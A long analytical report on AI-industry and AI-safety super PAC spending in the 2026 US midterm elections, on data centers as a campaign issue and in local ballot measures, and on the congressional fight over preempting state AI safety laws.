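Leading the Future made Bores its first target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. An early ad did talk about AI policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and a super PAC set up by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

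Bores lost on June 23 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, but Leading the Future did not target him. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies associated with the fight that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future opposed Bores, but his loss is weak evidence that its spending caused his defeat. Lasher was already the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had given $10 million to help him. Bores's supporters in the AI world also outspent his opponents there by more than two to one, so he should have benefited if advertising alone had decided the race.

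Bores's allies claim that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks gave Bores national press coverage and an enemy that many Democrats disliked. But in the same months he benefited from around $18 million in friendly advertising, which could have lifted an obscure candidate without any backlash. Nobody can separate the two effects, because nobody can know how he would have done with the attacks but without the support.

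Leading the Future spent $8 million in the primary without getting a friendlier representative. By October, Lasher was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First also missed its goal, which Kovacevich described as being able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

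Both networks spent a large part of their budgets on the fight over Bores. Sledge found that together they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their $50.7 million in primary spending.

### The general election

Leading the Future spent much less in the autumn. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, though it still had $34 million in the bank. Its final general-election total was about $10 million, mostly for seats that one party was sure to win, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by all the AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

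Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but super PACs of this kind usually prefer safe seats anyway, because a member who is certain to be in Congress next year is a more reliable ally than a candidate with an even chance of winning.

The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and its pro-data-center offshoot, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

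The table lists AI money in the closest races, using figures from Sataua and from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money was for the primaries, and the last column shows whether the side it supported won in November. The Alliance for a Better Future is a separate conservative AI group.

| Race | Who spent | For or against | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
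| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | For Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | For Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | For Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
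| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | For Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Against Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | For Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
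| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, Public First's won two of four, and the Alliance for a Better Future's won none. Party predicts these results better than position on AI does. Ten of the 11 races had a Democratic candidate, and the Democrat won all ten. In the Nebraska race, which had no Democrat, the Republican Pete Ricketts beat an independent.

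Headlines about the midterms often gave larger sums because they added AI money to crypto money. White's total of $250 million for the two industries includes about $170 million from crypto. She also counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a seat in the Senate. Reports about the March primaries in Illinois also combined the two industries, which spent nearly $20 million there and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Matt Brown, 2026). Crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million of that trying to stop one Senate candidate, Juliana Stratton.

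Totals for AI super PACs also leave out Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. He gave more than $400 million in the midterms, by far the most of any donor and more than five times the $79 million figure, though his political aims go well beyond AI policy.

### Why win rates say little

After the election, Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported losing candidates.

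The effect of money on a race is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = chance of winning with the money − chance of winning without it

However much a super PAC spends on a candidate who is 99% certain to win, it can't raise the chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Any group can therefore improve its win rate by giving small sums to many sure winners. In April, *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (Shaw, 2026) found that AI groups had won nearly all their races. Small gifts to safe candidates may still buy goodwill, but a win rate doesn't measure that kind of influence.

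Close races are more informative, but there were too few of them for even a valuable effect to be visible. If AI money raised a candidate's chance of winning an even race from 50% to 55%, it would add about half a win over 11 races. Luck alone typically moves the number of wins in 11 even races by more than one and a half.

The Democratic wave adds another problem, because it moved all the races in the same direction. Graham's defeat in a normally Republican state is weak evidence of a backlash against AI money, since Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000. The money may have hurt her by giving Andrews a nickname to use, but it may also have kept the result closer than it would have been. Chow accurately describes the pro-AI groups as struggling to turn spending into victories, but most of Public First's Republicans lost too. Ricketts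 was the exception, and Fairshake had spent $13.5 million against his opponent, nearly 50 times what Public First spent to help him.

### Whether the money raised the profile of AI

Bores said that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and in Manhattan he was probably right. Elsewhere, the networks did little to make voters think about AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that they spent more than $50 million through their affiliates in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* makes the same point about crypto's ads, which don't try to persuade voters that crypto is important.

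After the New York primary, AI was still a minor issue nationally. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39. Advertisements that didn't mention AI probably caused little of that rise, especially since people were also reading about data centers and layoffs.

The spending had more effect as a campaign issue. Andrews in South Carolina and Bores in New York both campaigned against the people paying for the attacks or supporting their opponents. Even if a super PAC's ads don't mention AI, the other candidate can still tell voters where the money came from.

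By the autumn, newer groups were trying to make AI an election issue. The Guardrails Alliance ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, and criticized members of both parties. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, announced $4 million in spending and attacked Republicans over their records on AI.

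### Whether it tied safety to one party

Both main networks tried to avoid becoming partisan. Public First supported Republicans in Florida, Alabama and Nebraska. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. AI-skeptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Regardless of what Public First intended, a Republican in Congress could reasonably conclude that the AI safety movement was mostly a threat to Republicans.

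Some of the advertising also carried party cues. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad that praised AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat, and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". A Republican voter with no opinion about AI rules could learn from that ad which side they belonged to. The purchase was small, so few voters can have seen the ad, but groups could spend much more to repeat the message. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a "much more partisan" plan. They attribute part of its trouble to recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some with partisan moves. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, came to regret giving it money, according to one of his employees.

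The money gave both parties some reason to associate safety rules with Democrats, but it did not make the issue purely partisan. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after criticizing AI super PACs and defying the White House over his AI transparency bill.

### Whether it frightened legislators

Fiefia said he would keep working on AI in his new seat. Axios concluded from his win and Bores's near miss that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Abdul El-Sayed went much further than either, calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, and won Michigan's Senate race.

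These examples can't show that the threat failed, because they include only politicians who ignored it. A legislator who saw the $8 million spent against Bores and quietly dropped a bill wouldn't appear among them. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after that spending, in states where the networks were active and states where they weren't. No such study seems to exist yet.

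The threat is probably weaker than it was in 2024. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of it, and that Brown's victory gave them less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future relied on Fairshake's reputation and has now suffered a similar defeat in South Carolina. It also faces rivals who will pay to defend its targets, support that crypto's opponents largely lacked in 2024.

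Companies can also influence legislators through lobbying, which doesn't depend on winning elections. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, slightly more than the two AI networks spent in all of the 2026 primaries.

### What the spenders concluded

Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The claim suits its fundraising and leaves out the network's own losing candidates. Leading the Future has been quieter. When Bores lost, Vlasto said only that the group would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", a friendlier description of regulation than its early ads gave. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left to spend.

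Sam Altman told Politico a month before the election that putting AI companies' money into campaigns was clearly not working, and that he didn't expect it to improve people's attitudes to the technology. He said the industry had to solve the problems that worried people, and that many in it showed no understanding of the situation (InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview). Altman had his own reasons to say this, since OpenAI's staff had complained for months about Brockman's donation. He was also judging the money by whether it improved public opinion of AI. Leading the Future set out to influence politicians, and a super PAC can do that even if public opinion of the industry gets worse.

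## Data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs mostly avoided the subject of AI in their ads, but Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by late September. In November, local voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they had a direct say, in both Republican and Democratic areas. Democrats who campaigned against data centers also won several major races, but many of them would probably have won anyway because it was such a good year for the party.

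### Power prices in the 2025 elections

Data centers first mattered in state elections in November 2025, mainly because of electricity bills. New Jersey and Virginia share a regional power grid, whose operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Those payments rose about ninefold for the year that began in June 2025, and the grid's independent monitor attributed most of the increase to data centers.

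In New Jersey's race for governor, all the top ads were about the economy, and the two sides fought over who was to blame for rising electric bills, according to nims360's *Democrats hold key edge in November* (2025), a blog's copy of a campaign report. Democrat Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, Democrat Abigail Spanberger said data centers should pay their fair share of power costs. Sherrill and Spanberger both won easily.

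In Georgia, Democrats won both open seats on the Public Service Commission, the state board that sets electricity rates, with over 60% of the vote, a year after Trump had carried the state. Compared with the 2024 presidential election, the Democratic margin grew by more than 20 points in Georgia but only by around nine in Virginia and New Jersey.

That difference suggests power prices moved votes, but not necessarily that data centers did. Much of the increase in Georgia's bills came from the cost of two new nuclear reactors. Turnout was also low, and heavily Democratic Atlanta was electing a mayor on the same day. Voters moved left in every major election that year, according to Axios' *Off-cycle elections send Republicans a clear midterms warning* (2025), so Democrats would have gained ground in all three states even with cheap electricity.

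### A part of AI that towns can refuse

A data center needs land, power, often a lot of water, and usually a local permit. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that these requirements made data centers a convenient way to express broader worries about AI, since communities can block a building much more easily than they can stop companies from releasing new technology.

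Many residents also expected to lose more than they gained. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, 77% worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live near one. Data centers employ few people once they are running. Mills reports that participants in Brent Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When participants learned that the buildings support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

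Building trades unions defended data centers in Congress and at town meetings because construction creates a lot of work, according to Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. As developers looked for large rural sites, conservative ranchers and farmers who opposed the projects formed unusual alliances with environmental groups that shared their concern about water and farmland. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged well permits for a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. A water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, who had heard the same worries from farmers, ran for the county commission as a Republican.

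In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found that 44% of Americans favored building data centers and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer in polls by Annenberg, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

People also object more to data centers the closer they are to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationwide, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

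Some of the anger was about who made the decision. In the TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. State officials had often courted developers before residents knew about a project. *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) reports that Louisiana's head of economic development heard her first data center pitch fifteen minutes after her appointment. In a May poll by Napolitan News (2026), two-thirds of voters wanted state or local governments to decide on data centers, and 25% wanted the federal government to decide.

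### The local ballot measures

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures about data centers on November 3. Voters sided against data centers on 40 of them, approving 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before approval of large industrial projects.

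Lundry's own tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), lists 47 measures instead of 41. It includes nine whose ballot text didn't mention data centers, which may account for some of the difference. Harwood was the restrictive side's only loss in both counts. That side won 73% of about 260,000 votes.

Lundry also sorted the measures by type:

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
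|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers (advisory only) | 10 | 81% |
| Whether to allow a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary halt (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| A general rule for approving development | 5 | 51% |
| A bond for large data centers that seek a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The weak result for general rules should interest supporters of AI safety policy, because audits and pre-release reviews are also procedures. Voters who overwhelmingly wanted to stop a particular data center were much less sure about a process for reviewing data centers. But there were only five of these measures, and the average rises to 57% without Harwood, which is tiny. The measures also never mentioned data centers, so some voters may not have realized what they were for.

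Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly. Morgan County, Illinois, which usually votes Republican, voted 88% for restriction, while Alhambra, a city in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, voted 83% to lock in its ban. These results fit Nathaniel Persily's remark that he saw little party difference in the places that passed restrictions.

The places that voted on data centers weren't typical of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have organized against a project or officials expect a fight, and a town that welcomes data centers has little reason to hold a vote. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Polls are a better guide to opinion in the rest of the country, and they show more difference between the parties.

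### Republican and Democratic voters

Lundry reports that in the CBS News exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were against having a data center in their community. Most people in each group were opposed, but the share was 25 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

The majority view among Republicans depends heavily on the poll question. In a July poll for Politico, 53% of Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. When Napolitan News explained in simple terms what a data center does, 60% of Republicans favored one in their community.

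CNBC's October poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), may explain part of the variation. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, 29% supported one, and about three in ten did neither. Democrats were much firmer, with 80% opposed and 4% in favor. Some Republicans without strong feelings may have told exit pollsters they were opposed because they had to choose a side.

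Republicans and Democrats already differed over data centers before the campaign. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters and 24% of Democratic-leaning voters supported building them locally, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. By April, 53% to 55% of Republicans and 73% to 76% of Democrats opposed them, depending on the wording of the question.

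*Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as increasingly polarized because opposition had grown much faster among Democrats since January. But with MAGA supporters left out, the gap between the parties was 18 to 25 points in all four polls that had figures for both. Voters in both parties turned against data centers, though it is less clear that they moved further apart.

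### The governors' races and the national swing

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for years. All three states are hubs of data center construction, and all three winners had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that each had promised a moratorium on new construction.

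In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott. To protect himself on the issue, Abbott had by August ordered regulators to make sure data centers weren't raising Texans' electricity bills and promised to take away a tax break worth more than a billion dollars a year. In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governor's race, and Sherrod Brown won the Senate race after calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers". A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

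The memo is evidence that professionals on the losing side thought the issue was hurting them. But Democrats were also gaining in places where data centers were a smaller issue, and voters had other reasons to vote against Republicans, including high prices and the war in Iran. Democrats won a Senate seat in Texas on the same day, so Hinojosa's victory doesn't need a separate explanation.

To separate the effect of data centers from the national swing, researchers would need to compare similar places:

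effect = Democratic gain where data centers were an issue − Democratic gain in similar places where they weren't

If Democrats gained 12 points in counties with disputed projects and 10 points in otherwise similar counties, data centers might account for the 2-point difference. No one seems to have published such a comparison yet. It would be difficult because anger about data centers had spread well beyond the places where companies wanted to build.

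Several commentators instead argue from individual results. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. But Democrats had many surprise victories in 2026, so a writer looking for one in a place with a disputed data center was likely to find it.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. That count alone doesn't show that being a booster hurt them, because many other Republicans may also have been boosters. If 80% of the Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if AI had not influenced any votes.

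Pennsylvania's governor's race is hard to reconcile with the claim that data centers decided elections. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, had supported data centers, and his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to technology companies. Shapiro then signed an order setting new rules for data centers and won another term. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, made a similar change and lost. The national swing helped Shapiro and hurt Abbott, and it may have mattered more than how convincing either man's change of position was.

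### Whether the ads worked

Spending on data center ads grew sharply over the year. As of August, they made up 0.25% of the issue-ad spending recorded by AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, according to its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026). Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026) reports a total of $173 million by October 31. A postelection memo from the group Climate Power put the total at $311 million. Campaigns can't have spent the other $138 million in the three days before the election, so the two counts presumably didn't cover the same ads.

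One piece of evidence suggests the money was wasted. Reason reports that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its source is a chart Dave Vorland posted on X the day after the election. Reason doesn't say which races the chart covers, how much advertising counted as "fronting" the issue, or whether "worse" means a lower vote share or a smaller gain since the last election.

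Even with perfect data, the comparison would have a selection problem, because candidates chose whether to run these ads. Suppose the ads added one point to a Democrat's vote everywhere, but Democrats ran them mainly in Republican areas, where they would otherwise have won 46%. Suppose Democrats in friendlier areas didn't run them and won 54%. The candidates with data center ads would finish with 47%, seven points behind the others, even though the ads had helped them.

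This example is plausible because developers often choose rural land, which tends to be in Republican areas, and attacking data centers is an obvious way for a Democrat to appeal to Republican voters there. Measuring each candidate's gain since the last election would fix only part of the problem. A campaign that is doing badly may try a new subject late in the race, and the ads would then look like the cause of its trouble.

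Selection could also make the ads look more effective than they were. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for governor or Congress in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. The group argues that campaigns test a message carefully before paying to broadcast it, so the fact that so many chose this one is strong evidence that it worked. But if campaigns ran the ads mainly where they tested well, those candidates would do better than randomly chosen candidates would with the same ads. Tech Oversight wanted Democrats to keep using the message and was writing before the results were known. At about the same time, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that anti-data-center messages were performing poorly.

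Reason's alternative explanation for Vorland's chart is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't set themselves apart. Ad spending up to August supports this. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that data center ads for Republicans had cost over $22 million and those for Democrats over $21 million, and that both sides were largely making the same argument. Two candidates who promise the same thing may both be responding to voters, even if neither gains from it.

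A better study would compare neighboring counties in different television markets. Their voters would have the same candidates and similar local concerns but would have seen different amounts of advertising.

### Whether the issue belongs to the Democrats

Opposition to data centers initially came from both parties. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects by March 2025 were Republicans. This is partly because companies wanted to build in rural areas, where most local officials are Republicans. But it also means many Republicans had taken a position before Trump made his own view widely known.

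In August 2026, Trump defended data centers while most politicians were distancing themselves from them. He said that if he were a governor or a mayor with the chance to get a large one, "I would absolutely want it", because of the jobs and tax revenue, but he admitted that data centers needed "a little public relations help".

Trump's support seems to have put off Democrats more than it persuaded Republicans. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* in February 2026, 49% of Harris supporters backed a plan to build more data centers. Support dropped to 28% when pollsters described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI models. Among people undecided about the midterms, it fell from 36% to 15%. That wording also introduced AI models, so Trump's name may not explain the whole drop. The drop still fits the party-cue prediction of how voters react to the other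 party's leader.

Republican candidates didn't follow Trump's lead. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that both parties went from mostly positive to mostly negative about data centers, and that Republicans were more negative than Democrats. The Republican Party is unlikely to lose the issue completely while so many of its candidates agree with voters.

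Democrats became the more vocal opponents of data centers in the autumn. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, the Climate Power memo attributed $234 million of the $311 million in advertising to Democrats and $71 million to Republicans. The parties' spending had been level in August. If the memo's count is comparable with NPR's, Democrats spent over four times as much as Republicans after that. The doubt about the total also applies to this ratio, but the change is probably too large to come only from different methods.

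Voters may have begun to favor Democrats on data centers. A Rainey Center poll found that voters trusted the two parties equally on the issue, at 38% each. A later Hart Research poll for Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point lead in battleground districts, where the group said neither party had led in August.

Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and wants the new Congress to make technology companies supply their data centers with new clean power, so it has reasons to tell Democrats that the issue helped them. In the poll, 56% agreed that Trump and Republicans put data centers "ahead of the American people", but that wording invites the answer the group wanted. Voters who had just elected Democrats may also have rated them higher on nearly everything, so a 21-point lead means little without the party's lead on other issues for comparison.

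Democrats may find it harder to keep a political advantage on data centers than to win one, because they now govern several states where companies want to build, and the construction unions among their traditional allies want the jobs. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. In Virginia, Spanberger chose to give data centers priority access to the grid if they invest in clean power. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, opposes a national ban because some areas want the investment.

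### Whether the anger helps AI safety

Candidates promised much more about data centers than about AI safety. In the Democratic ads that Tech Oversight counted, the most common theme linked technology companies and data centers to the high cost of living or to corruption in Washington, although some candidates warned of AI's dangers. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia promised to halt data center construction. In Ohio, Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

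A few winning candidates campaigned on AI safety, including Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Micah Lasher in Manhattan, who also wanted a moratorium on data centers. Their victories are weak evidence that AI safety and opposition to data centers help each other politically, since Lasher's district is safely Democratic and El-Sayed benefited from a national Democratic wave.

Supporters of AI safety have good reasons to want an alliance with opponents of data centers. The campaign against data centers has organized people in both parties, which groups that warn about catastrophe have struggled to do. It has also made politicians less afraid of technology companies, and a legislator who has voted against the industry once has less to lose by doing so again. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that having fewer data centers could slow the development of dangerous systems and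 leave more time to make them safe.

States could connect the two issues by demanding safety audits in return for the permits, grid connections and tax exemptions that companies want. A developer that would fight an audit law in court might accept an audit to get a site it badly needs. But many data centers belong to companies that rent out computing power and don't train frontier models themselves, so the condition might fall on the wrong firm.

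The first argument against relying on an alliance with opponents of data centers is that their main concern may not be harms from AI. In TrueDot's survey, more people worried about higher electricity bills than about those harms. A governor can address the worry about bills by making companies pay for their own power, without restricting what they train. A moratorium also lets politicians show they have stood up to the industry without writing a complicated safety law.

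CNBC's poll also shows that people can oppose a nearby data center without wanting to restrict AI development. Among MAGA supporters, more opposed a nearby data center than supported one, but 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and only 27% favored a pause.

Restricting data center construction may not slow AI much, because companies can build elsewhere. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% wanted the United States to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build at home. Moving a data center abroad would resolve those local concerns, but it could make the models trained there harder for American inspectors to examine.

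If voters come to associate the data center issue with Democrats, Republican voters could see any restriction on AI as part of the same Democratic campaign, including rules on testing models that most of them now support. In Newsweek's scorecard, the parties in Congress were far apart on data centers but still close on safety, so safety groups risk losing that agreement if they link the two issues.

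The case for an alliance relies more on what could happen than on what voters have said they want. Brookings may be right that opposition to data centers reflects a deeper fear of AI, but nobody has shown that people who oppose a data center are more likely to support safety tests after accounting for party. Climate Power asked the new Democratic majority to ensure that technology companies pay for their own power and grid connections, that new data centers run on new clean energy, and that communities have a real say over projects. Congress could do all three without changing how anyone tests AI models.

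## Whether public attention produced AI safety laws

By the November 2026 midterms, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, but Congress had not. Public attention explains this poorly. State legislators wrote the first two laws before AI mattered much to voters. Public attention reached Congress in 2026, but it produced only draft bills, letters and promises of hearings.

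### How often states do what voters want

Majorities often don't get the laws they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated public support in each state for 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, law enforcement, health care and education, and compared it with the state's actual policy. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

They also found that policy was highly responsive to opinion. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 80% of people in one state and 60% in another want an audit law, and only the first state passes one. Policy has responded to opinion, because the state with more support got the law, but the majority in the other state didn't get the law it wanted.

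Lax and Phillips found that an issue's salience was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched opinion, as Culpepper would expect. They also found that states followed their general ideology and dominant party further than their voters' views on the issue justified. Public attention may therefore help a popular AI safety bill in one state while party loyalty stops the same bill in another.

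*Democratic deficit on salient issues* finds that, across seven health and immigration policies, states were more likely to bring policy into line with public opinion when a large majority agreed. Polls usually show large majorities for AI safety rules, so on this evidence the rules should have a better than even chance of becoming law.

Individual legislators follow majority opinion somewhat more often than whole states do. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority of their constituents 66% of the time. That figure only covers questions that reached a vote, and party leaders can stop a popular bill by never putting it to a vote. In Congress, AI safety bills have mostly failed that way.

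### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a 10-year ban on state AI regulation into their tax bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they could have passed the ban without any Democratic votes. Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she backed out and proposed removing the ban altogether. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

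The 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost, and other Republicans may have done the same. The ban's supporters couldn't keep their own party united, but the vote doesn't show that all 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

Nearly all Democrats opposed the ban, as did child safety groups and Republican populists such as Steve Bannon. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Technology companies and investors were its main supporters outside government.

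State officials' interests explain this coalition better than voters' attention does. Few voters were following the subject in mid-2025, but every governor and attorney general, whatever their party, stood to lose power. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Public opinion probably helped indirectly, because no senator had reason to fear voters would punish a vote against the ban.

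State legislators are less committed to local control when they can take the power for themselves. Illinois's frontier-model law bars the state's cities from regulating AI, and California's also overrides local rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Late in 2025, the White House tried to add the ban to the annual defense bill. That bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of her party's main negotiators on AI in the House, gives a Democratic account in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

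Trump signed his executive order on December 11. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

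A president can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What Congress offered in return

After two attempts to ban state AI laws without concessions failed, supporters of preemption began to offer something in exchange. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to put the government's AI testing center into law, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft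 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party divided between compromising with Republicans and pursuing much broader rules of its own.

Meanwhile, the White House was offering to accept the Kids Online Safety Act, a national age-verification rule and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). All three measures dealt with children or impersonation, and none required anyone to test a frontier model.

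By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A year earlier, Republicans had sought to override state laws without offering anything in return.

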